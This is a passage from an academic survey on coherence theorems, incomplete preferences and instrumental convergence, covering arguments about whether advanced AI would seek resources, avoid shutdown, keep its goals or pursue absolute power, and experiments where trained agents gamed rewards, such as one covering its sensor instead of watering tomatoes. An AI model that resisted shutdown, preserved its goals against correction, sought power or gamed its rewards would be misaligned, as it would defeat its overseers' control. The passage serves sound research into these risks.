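Thornley answers by treating an uncertain future as a lottery. Suppose that after trading mushroom for anchovy, the agent has an even chance of being offered pepperoni, which it would accept. The trade is then a lottery that gives pepperoni half the time and anchovy otherwise. If the agent prefers either the lottery or mushroom, it chooses the one it prefers. If it has a preferential gap between them, neither choice is dominated. Either choice may turn out badly, but that is also true of an expected-utility maximizer's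 bets.

The egg example shows that the objection still has some force. Suppose a coin toss determines the agent's options. If the coin lands heads, the agent can have either the egg and a dollar, or the album alone. If the coin lands tails, the agent can have either the egg alone, or the album and a dollar.

| Plan | After heads | After tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always the egg | Egg and $1 | Egg |
| Always the album | Album | Album and $1 |
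| Follow the dollar | Egg and $1 | Album and $1 |
| Avoid the dollar | Album | Egg |

Once the coin has landed, the agent has a preferential gap between the two options and hasn't yet turned anything down, so Thornley's original policy lets it take either. It could therefore pass up the dollar whether the coin lands heads or tails, even though taking the dollar each time gives the same even chance of an egg or an album, plus a dollar. To rule this out, the agent has to compare whole plans before the toss, as the Caprice Rule allows.

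So chance does make the agent settle some things in advance, but not whether the egg is better than the album, since the other three plans remain open. An observer could match each of those three to a maximizer. Someone who values the egg at least a dollar more than the album always takes the egg, someone who values the album at least a dollar more always takes the album, and someone whose valuations are closer than that takes whichever item comes with the dollar. No maximizer strictly prefers to take whichever item comes without the dollar, because the album would have to be worth over a dollar more than the egg and the egg over a dollar more than the album.

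Whether an agent with preference gaps must reject the plan of avoiding the dollar depends on which principle governs choices like this, which philosophers call "opaque sweetening". Statewise Maximality permits the plan because, however the coin lands, the agent never gets something it likes less than what following the dollar would have given it. Stochastic Dominance rules the plan out because following the dollar gives the agent the same chances of better outcomes. Francis and Gustafsson (2025) argue for Stochastic Dominance in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*.

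Repeating the choice strengthens their case. After a thousand tosses, an agent that always turns down the dollar will have about as many eggs and albums as one that always takes it, but a thousand dollars less. Each time it gave up a dollar, it got a different object in return, so a rule against losing money for nothing in any single case wouldn't have stopped it.

Without completeness, how much of expected-utility theory survives depends on the other axioms. Nau, in *The shape of incomplete preferences*, removes completeness from Anscombe and Aumann's axioms and finds that a convex set of expected utilities replaces the single one. The agent then prefers one option to another when every member of the set ranks it higher. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) goes further and recommends giving up independence too. It proves that when preferences are incomplete over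 a rich enough range of outcomes, independence conflicts with Negative Dominance, which requires that an agent who prefers one lottery to another also prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. On that view, an agent that already departs from expected utility by having incomplete preferences also has reason to violate independence.

### Petersen's theorems

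Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proved a general version of the claim that gaps in an agent's preferences need not lead to losses. Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if its preferences never force it to take a sure loss and it never accidentally accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. Under Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent lists the plans it finds acceptable now and picks any plan that no other plan on the list beats from an earlier point of view.

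Agents that follow the rule are invulnerable when they know the decision tree, and also under uncertainty if they reason backwards from their own later choices. If they only look ahead and choose their favorite plan at each step, the proof also requires that the probability of an event not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. The trees can be any finite size, and preferences needn't be transitive, as long as no cycle of options, each at least as good as the next, contains a strict preference.

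Petersen uses the term "trammelling" for the worry that the rule might make the agent behave as if its preferences were complete. The first answer uses the example of a mule that can't compare hay with water. Once the mule sets off toward the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could equally well have gone to the water, so it hasn't acquired a preference.

Theorems also cover the case where the agent discovers branches of the tree that it hadn't imagined. If the new branches lead only to outcomes it already knew were available, its choices remain as arbitrary as before. If they lead to new outcomes, some trammelling can occur. For example, an agent that chose the album over the egg, and is then unexpectedly offered the egg minus a dollar, has to keep the album. But if we sort the outcomes into classes, so that the agent can compare any two in the same class and none in different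 classes, at least as many outcomes as there are classes stay open to arbitrary choice. When the outcomes are eggs and albums with varying amounts of cash, the best egg option and the best album option always stay open.

Wentworth commented that this "just frontloads all the trammelling". On his reading, the agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves like a maximizer whose preferences fit that plan. He cares because Thornley hopes to use gaps to build AI systems that let people switch them off, and a system that had arbitrarily picked a plan in which it stays on might defend that plan.

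The coin example supports both Petersen and Wentworth. The agent's preferences never become complete, as Petersen says, and each plan it might follow is one that some maximizer would also follow, as Wentworth fears. Whether avoiding waste leads to maximization therefore depends partly on whether the question covers everything the agent would be willing to do or only the plan it follows. This distinction makes little difference to predictions about resources, because an agent with incomplete preferences still prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone, and the album with a dollar to the album alone.

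### From undominated choices to probabilities

Even if we grant completeness for outcomes, we still have to derive probabilities from the avoidance of waste. Wentworth's favorite argument treats the agent's utility in each possible state of the world as a separate objective. A strategy is Pareto-optimal if no other strategy does better in one state without doing worse in another.

Suppose a farmer doesn't know whether the year will be wet or dry, and has four ways to plant:

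| Planting | Utility if wet | Utility if dry |
|---|---|---|
| All rice | 10 | 0 |
| Mostly rice | 8 | 6 |
| Mostly wheat | 6 | 8 |
| All wheat | 0 | 10 |

None of these dominates another. A farmer who plants mostly rice acts like an expected-utility maximizer who thinks the probability of a wet year is between 1/2 and 3/4. With a lower probability, mostly wheat would have higher expected utility, and with a higher one, all rice would. On a graph with one axis for each kind of year, we can draw a straight line through the point for the farmer's choice that leaves no other option above it. The slope of the line gives the ratio of the two probabilities.

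But a commenter gave a case where this fails. You can bet $1 on either heads or tails in a coin toss and receive $3 if you are right, or you can refuse to bet. Your utility is your gain in dollars.

| Choice | Gain if heads | Gain if tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | 2 | −1 |
| Bet on tails | −1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |

Refusing isn't dominated, since either bet can lose. Let p be the probability of heads. A bet on heads has an expected gain of 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1, so refusing is at least as good only if p is at most 1/3. A bet on tails has an expected gain of 2 − 3p, so refusing is at least as good only if p is at least 2/3. No value of p satisfies both conditions.

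The argument also requires convexity, which means that if two combinations of utilities are achievable, then so is every weighted average of them, or something at least as good. The farmer's chosen point passed the test without this assumption, but the argument needs it for the coin bet. One way to get convexity is to let the agent randomize. If it chooses heads or tails by tossing a second coin, its expected gain is 50 cents whichever way the first coin lands, which is better than refusing the bet.

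The argument looks circular because it values a random choice by its expected utility in order to show that agents maximize expected utility. Wentworth replied that it is less circular than it seems. It assumes expected utility only for randomness in the agent's own actions, and derives probabilities for the state of the world. That is a fair answer to someone who doubts only the use of such probabilities, but it gives no reason to accept the independence axiom, which is about known chances.

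A divisible resource can avoid the problem. If you can put 50 cents on heads and 50 cents on tails, you get back $1.50 however the coin lands. Refusing then means passing up a guaranteed profit of 50 cents, whatever the probabilities are. Convexity here comes from the betting rules and from being able to divide money, so it wouldn't hold for eggs and albums.

Valdes (2023), in *Let's look for coherence theorems*, tested a broader conjecture, in which a strategy counts as maximization if it is best for some probabilities and some utility function that ranks outcomes in the right order. Refusing the coin bet counts, because someone who thinks heads and tails are equally likely may dislike losing a dollar at least as much as they would like winning two.

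The conjecture still fails. In Valdes's counterexample, you may refuse to play, or play and name a whole number. You lose if you name the hidden number and win otherwise. Refusing isn't dominated, since any number you name could be the hidden one. But however you assign probabilities to infinitely many numbers, some must have probabilities as close to zero as you like. If losing is a million times as bad as winning is good, you can name a number with a probability below one in two million, which gives playing a higher expected utility than refusing. So no probabilities and utilities make refusing the best choice. Valdes thinks the conjecture is provable for games that last one turn, and leaves open whether it holds for games with a fixed maximum length. Because the example relies on infinitely many options, it is less useful as a guide to how machines behave than as a refutation of the general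 conjecture.

### Bales on exploitation

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, asks whether the argument works if it is used only to model advanced AI as maximizing expected utility, without claiming that the system calculates expected utilities. He rejects all three premises he identifies: that violating any of the four axioms exposes an agent to a guaranteed loss, that advanced AI won't be exposed to such losses, and that knowing a system acts like a maximizer helps predict what it will do.

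He appeals to continuity to argue against the first premise. Suppose an agent won't accept any risk, however small, of some terrible outcome in exchange for a moderate gain. It will pay a penny to remove a 10 percent risk, a 1 percent risk or a 0.001 percent risk. That may be foolish, but it isn't a sure loss, because each penny reduces the risk. A system that regarded some kinds of suffering as infinitely bad might behave this way.

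Bales disagrees with Thornley about completeness. In a note, he says he suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds when the aim is to model behavior, but he doesn't argue for this there. The coin example suggests why the aim might matter. In that example, a modeler could describe an agent with gaps in its preferences as a maximizer, whichever sensible plan it followed.

He argues against the second premise by weighing costs and benefits. Company boards face fierce competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. For example, a majority may prefer X to Y (Alice and Bob), Y to Z (Bob and Carol), and Z to X (Carol and Alice). Presumably nobody exploits this often enough to matter, or voting has other advantages. To exploit an AI system's preferences, someone would need to know about them, want to take advantage of them, and have the right goods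 to trade. Satisfying the axioms also doesn't protect against fraud or threats, which are how people usually lose money to each other.

Deciding exactly as a maximizer would is computationally intractable in a detailed model of the world. Developers could also spend the effort of making a system consistent on improving it in other ways, such as its understanding of the stock market. And a system with circular preferences might not prefer a consistent successor. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and its successor prefers A to C, the successor will pay to get A instead of C, even though the original system prefers C.

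Bales concedes that avoiding exploitation will probably push AI systems toward approximating expected-utility maximizers, especially in situations they often face or where someone is likely to exploit them. This claim is similar to Grace's view and much weaker than the theorem people thought they had.

Bales raises the familiar objection to the third premise that any behavior fits some utility function. To make useful predictions, we have to know something about the system's goals, perhaps from how developers train it or from a general tendency toward simple goals. Bales suggests that we may then learn more from those goals than from the mathematics of maximization.

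### Nearly avoiding waste

By June 2024 Wentworth had conceded some of this. He still thought Thornley's arguments were wrong in a few ways, but agreed that none of the classic theorems shows that a powerful agent must be an expected-utility maximizer, because they assume properties that a powerful agent doesn't obviously need. He also acknowledged that calling a strategy Pareto-suboptimal, meaning that the agent could have had more of one objective without less of another, requires first choosing a list of objectives, such as money, energy or utility in each state. Any behavior is optimal for a list made up to suit it, so he wants the objectives to be things we have some independent reason to care about.

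A powerful agent could produce enormous quantities of every resource and then use them badly. Wentworth expects real agents to be only approximately Pareto-optimal at best, but he knew of no theorems about approximate coherence, which he attributed to nobody having done the work. He hoped for a result linking how strongly a system steers the world to how much it must observe and how nearly coherent it must be, but the simplest version he tried didn't hold.

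A commenter offered a modest result. If convexity holds and no available strategy beats the agent's by more than some amount ε in every state at once, then the agent's expected utility is within ε of the maximum for some assignment of probabilities to the states. In the coin bet with a divisible stake, refusing costs 50 cents whichever way the coin lands, which is also the expected cost for someone who thinks heads and tails equally likely.

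So an agent that wastes little is close to some maximizer, provided it already has a utility function and its set of options is convex. The result is weaker for an agent rich enough to waste a lot, because the permitted gap grows with the waste. It also doesn't apply to an agent that can't compare the egg with the album, because that agent has no single utility function from which to measure the gap.

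## 2023 to 2026: the value of resources from weaker premises

The coherence argument needs only a weak form of instrumental convergence, in which a capable agent has a reason to avoid losing a resource and getting nothing back. Predicting that AI systems will acquire resources requires a stronger form, because acquiring things usually means giving something up. Starting in 2023, several philosophers separated these two claims and used models to show how much one must assume about an agent to establish each.

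### Worth having and worth pursuing

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?* (2023), divides Bostrom's thesis into two claims: that resources would be useful for an agent to have, and that it would be rational for the agent to pursue them. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the wealth. Similarly, an agent that only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to develop advanced technology first.

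Thorstad makes the same division and also considers a much stronger claim, that many intelligent agents would pursue such things far enough to permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. He doesn't doubt that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law.

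The coherence argument needs only the claim that resources are useful to have. Someone who is too honest to rob a bank and too busy to try to get rich can still object when Gustafsson's dean takes $60 from them and leaves them with the job offer they started with. Gallow points out that the claim becomes trivially true if power is defined as the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without giving anything up. But whether money gives an agent this kind of power depends on the agent's ends, so the definition doesn't show that money is useful to an agent whose ends are unknown.

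Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's argument requires an account of what it is to promote a goal, and that neither of two existing accounts supports dangerous convergence. On one account, roughly, an act promotes a goal if it makes success more probable, but whether it does so depends on the alternative it is compared with. Suppose an agent has a 50 percent chance of success if it does nothing, 60 percent if it gathers fuel first, and 70 percent if it starts work at once. Gathering fuel promotes the goal compared with doing nothing but sets it back compared with starting at once.

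### Gallow's random desires

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. He assigns each way the world might turn out a random number for how well it satisfies Sia. The numbers all have the same expected value, each is as likely to fall a given amount above that value as below it, and each is independent of the others. Sia chooses the act with the highest expected utility.

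So Gallow assumes maximization from the start. He assumes less about outcomes than the earlier models did, because two of his worlds can be identical except for what Sia did. Sia might want to calculate the digits of π and prefer not to stop to collect resources, even if they would speed up the work later. Gallow thinks real decisions are like this. He also thinks that Benson-Tilsen and Soares left such preferences out, as did Turner and colleagues.

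His first result is that, for any two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. The difference between their expected utilities is a weighted sum of random numbers, and that sum is as likely to be positive as negative. This holds even if one act is taking the resources and the other is leaving them alone.

With three or more acts, some biases appear. Suppose the values Sia places on worlds come from a bell curve. Two acts each lead to a known world, and the third tosses a coin between two further worlds. The value of the coin toss is an average of two numbers, and averages are less often extreme, so the toss is less likely to be the best act or the worst. It is best 30.4 percent of the time, and each of the others is best 34.8 percent of the time. Sia therefore leans toward acts that leave less to chance. Gallow sees no reason to think that acquiring resources leaves less to chance,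 and self-improvement might leave more, since Sia can't easily predict what an improved version of itself will choose.

Sia also leans toward acts that allow more choices later. Suppose it is offered one prize a day for ten days, and the game ends when it takes one. If it values the prizes independently, there is a nine in ten chance that its favorite comes after the first day, so it will probably wait. Gallow finds this kind of bias both in an agent that picks a plan and sticks to it and in one that predicts its own later choices and works backwards.

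This bias can favor risking death over staying alive. Gallow describes a game in which Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. More plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so, other things being equal, a random Sia that sticks to its plans will probably play roulette.

Sia's last bias is toward keeping its desires. Suppose it will later choose between two prizes. If it keeps its present desires, it will get the prize it now prefers, but if it changes them, it will choose according to the new ones. When the values are drawn independently from the same bell curve, keeping its desires is the better option two times in three. Gallow finds no general bias toward the rest of Bostrom's list, which includes resources, technology and better thinking.

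### Whole plans and first moves

A commenter on Gallow's draft described a world in which an agent can improve its technology or gather resources early and use them later, and expected most agents with random desires to do so. Gallow answered that an early grab for power may leave more plans available, which favors it, but may also make the results less predictable, which counts against it. He didn't know which of these two biases would be stronger.

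The commenter replied that comparing pairs of acts is the wrong test when the acts are whole plans, because any two particular plans may be equally likely to be the better one even though nearly all the best plans begin by improving technology. To remove both of the biases Gallow identified, the commenter suggested making the world fully predictable and having better technology increase the effect of each later action but not the number of actions.

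For example, suppose Sia has ten turns to move a slider. On the first, it can move the slider one notch left or right, or fit a stronger motor. On the other nine, it can only move the slider left or right, by ten notches if it has the motor and one notch if it doesn't. Each first choice leaves 2⁹ = 512 ways to continue. If Sia values every complete history independently, as in Gallow's model, each first choice is best a third of the time, so there is no bias toward the motor.

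Suppose Sia cares only about how close the slider ends to some target, and every target from 90 notches left to 90 notches right is equally likely. Without the motor, the slider can't get past notch 10 in either direction. For any target more than 20 notches from the start, the motor brings the slider closer, so Sia should fit the motor for about 78 percent of targets.

The two cases differ in how Sia's values for different histories relate to each other. Under Gallow's independence condition, a slider at notch 49 and one at notch 51 are no more alike in value than one at 49 and one at −90. A goal about where the slider ends up gives nearby notches similar values, and it ignores which buttons Sia pressed. Gallow's result is correct for the desires he describes, but it doesn't settle whether an agent with more ordinary goals would lean toward resources, as the agent in this example does.

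### Tarsney's sets of lotteries

Tarsney's agents maximize expected utility over final outcomes, so he assumes both maximization and outcome-directedness. He assumes less than Gallow about how likely different utility functions are. He requires that swapping utilities between outcomes leaves a function equally likely, that no utility function is ruled out in advance, and that an agent that values all outcomes equally has probability zero. He doesn't require the utilities of different outcomes to be independent.

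Tarsney represents an agent's position by a decision tree of choices and chance events. Each strategy for the tree gives a lottery over final outcomes, and the agent's power depends on the set of lotteries it can choose from. He then compares these sets in four ways.

| Position X gives more power than Y if... | A random agent choosing between them |
|---|---|
| X offers every lottery that Y does, and some others | is more likely to choose X |
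| X also leaves room to shift the odds in every direction from any lottery in Y | chooses X with probability 1 |
| X offers every lottery in Y after some outcomes swap names, and some others | is at least as likely to choose X |
| X leaves room in every direction around such a renamed copy | is more likely to choose X |

He calls a goal weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position, strictly convergent if it is more likely to, and absolutely convergent if it does so with probability 1.

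The second row comes closest to describing a general-purpose resource. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely and an agent can't change that. A battery would let it move up to a tenth of the probability from any outcome to any other. If the outcomes are worth 1, 0.5 and 0 to the agent, its expected utility is 0.5 without the battery and 0.6 with it. To get the battery, it would accept any risk of the worst outcome below one in six, since 5/6 × 0.6 = 0.5. An agent with different utilities would accept a different risk, but any agent that isn't indifferent between all three outcomes would accept some.

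Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power increase an agent's power in this way, though he admits that it takes "quite a bit of idealization" to suppose that they help with every end. The first row covers information that an agent can get without giving anything up, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. It also covers survival, if a living agent could do nothing and so get the same lottery as a dead one. Real choices rarely fit either row exactly, because most acts rule out some options.

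### With less than maximization

The battery result doesn't need all of Tarsney's assumptions. The agent in the earlier example can't compare a Fabergé egg with a wedding album but prefers either to nothing. At first, it has a one in three chance of each of these three outcomes. With the battery, it can move a tenth of the probability from nothing to the egg. That is an improvement by its own preferences, provided it likes a better chance of something it prefers. It doesn't have to compare the egg with the album, so its preferences needn't be complete. The argument doesn't assume continuity either.

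The weakest premises that make a resource valuable may be roughly that the agent prefers at least one outcome to another, that it prefers better odds of the preferred outcome, and that the resource can improve those odds. None of these requires a coherence theorem. The second resembles the independence axiom, but it applies only to trading a worse outcome for a better one.

The result still doesn't cover some agents. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, it can use the battery to move probability from B to A, from C to B and from A to C. It likes each move, but together they return the odds to where they started. An agent with a rule against using batteries won't want one either. And a battery that arrives after the agent has already secured the egg makes no difference to it, so the result doesn't show that agents guard every unit of a resource.

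### When power has no single scale

Many pairs of positions don't stand in any of Tarsney's four relations. He proves that a ranking of every pair would have to put some pairs in an order that random agents needn't follow.

His proof uses a choice between two kinds of control. With four outcomes, an agent could take a shield, which lets it rule out one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. Or it could take a lever, which raises the probability of one outcome to 1/2 and leaves each of the others at 1/6.

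| Agent | Expected utility with the shield | Expected utility with the lever |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please (one outcome worth 1, three worth 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easy agent takes the shield and the hard one takes the lever. Which choice is more common depends on how many agents of each kind there are, and we can't infer that from our ignorance of their goals.

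This is a problem for using power as the measure of loss in a coherence argument. An observer who doesn't know what an agent wants can't tell whether it has lost power by swapping a shield for a lever. Quantities of a single resource, such as money, are easier to compare.

An agent's behavior is easier to predict when it has a good chance of absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No maximizer can do better than that. Absolute power would raise the hard agent's expected utility from 1/2 with the lever to 1, so the agent would accept any risk of complete failure below one half to get it. Power that is nearly absolute is nearly as attractive. But the easy agent with a shield already gets 1, so it has no reason to risk anything. Tarsney allows for such cases, saying that absolute power will tempt most maximizers unless their prospects without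 it are already very good or the downsides of seeking it are very large.

He thinks the result would tell us much less about AI systems in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people can't come close to absolute power and trying for more is risky. It's also possible to gain power without taking it from anyone. If friends ordering a pizza would all go along with whatever any one of them suggested, each has absolute power over the order. But when people want different things and won't defer, one person's power at least partly reduces another's.

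### Will the agent keep its goal?

Tarsney's agents are certain that their utilities won't change. This matters because the value of saving resources depends on what the agent will later do with them. A keeper who wants the beacon lit tomorrow, but expects by then to want it dark, has little reason to save fuel for it. So an argument that agents will accumulate resources over a long time works only if they also keep their goals, or at least expect to.

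Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. A robot might want to win at chess and then come to want stamps instead. While it wanted to win, it took the right means to winning. Afterwards, it no longer has that goal, so it isn't neglecting the means to any goal it has. They conclude that abandoning the goal is at no point a failure of means-end reasoning.

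The best reply to the timing problem is that changing a goal can itself be an act. Suppose the robot wants to win next year's games and knows pressing a button will make it stop caring about chess. Pressing the button would be a poor means to winning, chosen while the robot still wants to win. Gallow's result about keeping desires depends on this reasoning, since Sia judges the change by the desires it has when it decides. The timing problem is more convincing when a goal fades on its own, because the agent then never makes a choice that could be a poor means to its old goal.

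One commenter on *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* thought the dispute was about words. In this commenter's view, the agents to fear care about something in the way Gandhi cared about avoiding murder, which the commenter would call a terminal goal. Someone who wants there to be no murders has a reason not to take a pill that would make them a murderer, but someone who wants only to act on whatever desires they have at the time does not. The argument for goal preservation therefore needs the agent's goal to be about how the future goes, whatever the agent itself comes to want. This is a form of outcome-directedness, which means-end reasoning doesn't supply.

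### Goals that nobody has

Gallow and Tarsney both ask what agents with random goals would do. Thorstad doubts that this kind of exercise tells us much about real agents. He directs his criticism at Turner's theorems, which count the ways of rearranging an agent's values.

Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives an agent that prefers to rob her. If we add blackmail and murder to the list of things he could do, most ways of rearranging the numbers favor a crime, but Thorstad is no more likely to commit one. He thinks the same applies to an AI system with a fair capacity for moral learning and reasonably good training. There may be many more ways to harm people than to shut down, but that doesn't by itself make the system more likely to harm anyone.

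His other main objection is about how states are counted. Turner's theorems imply that agents tend to avoid shutdown because it is a single state that leads to no others. Thorstad proposes replacing shutdown with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave, and where it does something harmless such as counting sheep. In the corridor with rooms A, B and C, suppose a wing of 98 sheep-counting rooms replaces room A. The wing contains 98 of the 100 rooms where the robot could end up, so the robot ends up there under 98 percent of strict rankings.

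If this is how agents would behave, their tendency to avoid shutdown is easy to remedy. If a sensible agent would instead see that all the sheep-counting rooms are much the same, then the number of states isn't a good guide to behavior, and we can infer little from shutdown being a single state. Thorstad has some sympathy for the second answer.

A defender of the theorems can also accept it and count only differences that a plausible goal would be sensitive to. Few goals distinguish one sheep-counting room from another, while many distinguish a world with a cure for malaria from one without. But the result then depends on which goals are plausible.

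Thorstad also points out that avoiding shutdown isn't the same as disempowering people. He cites Gallow's suggestion that removing humans might reduce an agent's options by leaving fewer other agents to interact with. Even an agent that prefers to have more options might not value them enough to cause a catastrophe.

Tarsney answers part of this. He asks what an agent would tend to do by default if we knew nothing about its goals. He doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals, and he leaves open whether developers will find it hard to give them good ones. He adds that even a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about.

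The battery result holds for every agent that meets its conditions, whatever most goals favor, so Thorstad's objection to counting doesn't affect it. A defender of the coherence argument can therefore still explain why such an agent minds losing a useful resource. But forecasts that real systems will seek power require a view about which goals are likely, so the objection applies to them.

### Training as the missing premise

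The battery result still assumes an agent that cares about outcomes. Shah had questioned that assumption in his exchange with Turner. In a later reply to Shah's original essay, Yudkowsky argues that training can produce such an agent, because almost any training that grades later outcomes will penalize running around in circles, whatever preferences the circling might satisfy. He thinks natural selection did the same to animals, so in daily life they mostly behave as if they had ranked desires.

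Another participant in that discussion agreed that this was a legitimate way to fill the gap, and noted that developers already train systems this way, especially through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, a system attempts tasks whose results a program can check, such as math problems with known answers or code that has to pass tests. Training then makes whatever led to successful attempts more likely.

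The grade plays the role of money in a money pump. But a money pump harms an agent only if the agent has a use for the money, while training changes a system that gets bad grades whether or not the system cares about grades. The reason to expect capable systems to avoid waste then comes from what developers choose to reward and doesn't depend on the claim that agents value resources, so the reasoning would no longer be circular.

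It also divides the argument into a prediction about developers and a claim about agents that are good at steering toward outcomes. Participants in the discussion disagreed about whether "coherence argument" should cover both. One warned that defining coherence as effectiveness at bringing about future outcomes makes goal-directedness follow partly by definition. Yudkowsky's version avoids this problem as long as there is evidence from observation that developers reward outcomes and that training on outcomes has the expected effect.

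The strength of the pressure against waste depends on how the system is graded. Suppose a coding task allows ten steps and needs seven. Under pass-or-fail grading, a system that spends two steps going in circles gets the same grade as one that goes straight to the solution, while a system that wastes four steps fails. So training removes the waste that makes a system fail, and may leave the rest. Developers can increase the pressure by rewarding speed. They can also train a system to follow rules about how it works, for example by marking it down for editing the tests, which would teach it preferences about more than the outcome.

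One participant pointed out that the argument depends on future systems caring almost only about outcomes, which isn't obviously true and needs its own support. The participant's example was a classroom stock market with pretend money, where the pupils don't care how much they finish with. They want the prices to match their favorite funny numbers, so they pass up easy profits. Someone replied that these pupils would soon run out of money and that traders who followed coherent procedures would come to dominate, even if nobody was trying to be coherent. This seems right if pupils who run out of money have to stop trading. But the pupils who drop out haven't changed what they want, and the market selects for coherence about pretend money only because pupils need it to keep trading.

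The effect of training on outcomes also depends on what else shaped the system. Large language models first learn to predict human writing, which may give them human habits and scruples. Byrnes, in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), argues that this influence would fade in a system that kept developing for long enough through selection for results. He imagines opening a sealed box after a long time and finding intellectual progress comparable to what human civilization has made over centuries. In his view, ruthless pursuit of outcomes must either be in the box from the start or arise inside it, and he doubts that language models could make such progress at all. His argument gives a reason to expect outcome-directedness in a hypothetical system with far greater abilities, but it isn't evidence about how much present training produces.

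### Keys, trees and tomatoes

Experiments on simple agents show that training on outcomes can lead an agent to collect resources, though instrumental convergence doesn't always explain why. Thorstad describes a 2022 experiment in which Langosco di Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests with keys. The agent came to pursue keys as well as chests. In environments with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

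A key is a resource because it opens chests. If each key opens one chest and there are three chests, an agent that only wanted open chests would have no use for a fourth key. The trained agent's behavior looks like resource acquisition, but training had led it to value keys for their own sake. So when an AI system accumulates something, observers have to ask whether it is planning ahead or repeating what once earned a reward.

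In another experiment from 2022, Shah and colleagues trained an agent to harvest trees where trees were abundant. It learned to chop as fast as it could, and in new environments it caused deforestation, destroying its own supply. An agent can therefore learn to seek a resource without learning to avoid wasting it.

The tomato experiment by Leike and colleagues (2017) shows that an agent may pursue a different outcome from the one its developers intended. The researchers rewarded an agent for keeping the number of visibly dry tomatoes low. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Water was useful for growing tomatoes, but the agent could get its reward without any. Whether a trained system has a use for a resource therefore depends on what its training actually rewarded, and developers may be wrong about that.

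Thorstad thinks such examples tell us little about more advanced systems. The agents were very simple, and he argues that systems trained on a broad range of human knowledge are much less likely to make such mistakes. He asked GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best model, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies, and when he asked whether it would consider giving every living human tumors to speed up the research, it refused on moral grounds.

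The answer shows that the model could recognize the conflict between a goal and the harm done in pursuing it. But Thorstad gave the model its aim in a question and recorded what it said it would do in an imaginary situation, whereas the agents in the other experiments acquired their aims through training. A system can give the right answer about tumors or keys and still act differently when it is rewarded for finishing a task. One conversation also can't show how often a model would answer this way.

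An experimenter could test whether a trained system values a resource as a means by changing what the resource does. If the system stops collecting keys once there are no chests to open, and collects screwdrivers when a new task calls for them, it is probably choosing means to an outcome. That would be evidence of outcome-directedness that doesn't rely on a coherence theorem, though only for that system and similar tasks. To learn whether its preferences are also coherent, the experimenter would have to vary the terms of exchange, for example by offering to trade keys for screwdrivers at different rates and checking whether the system ever accepts a series of trades that leaves it with fewer of one and no more of the other.
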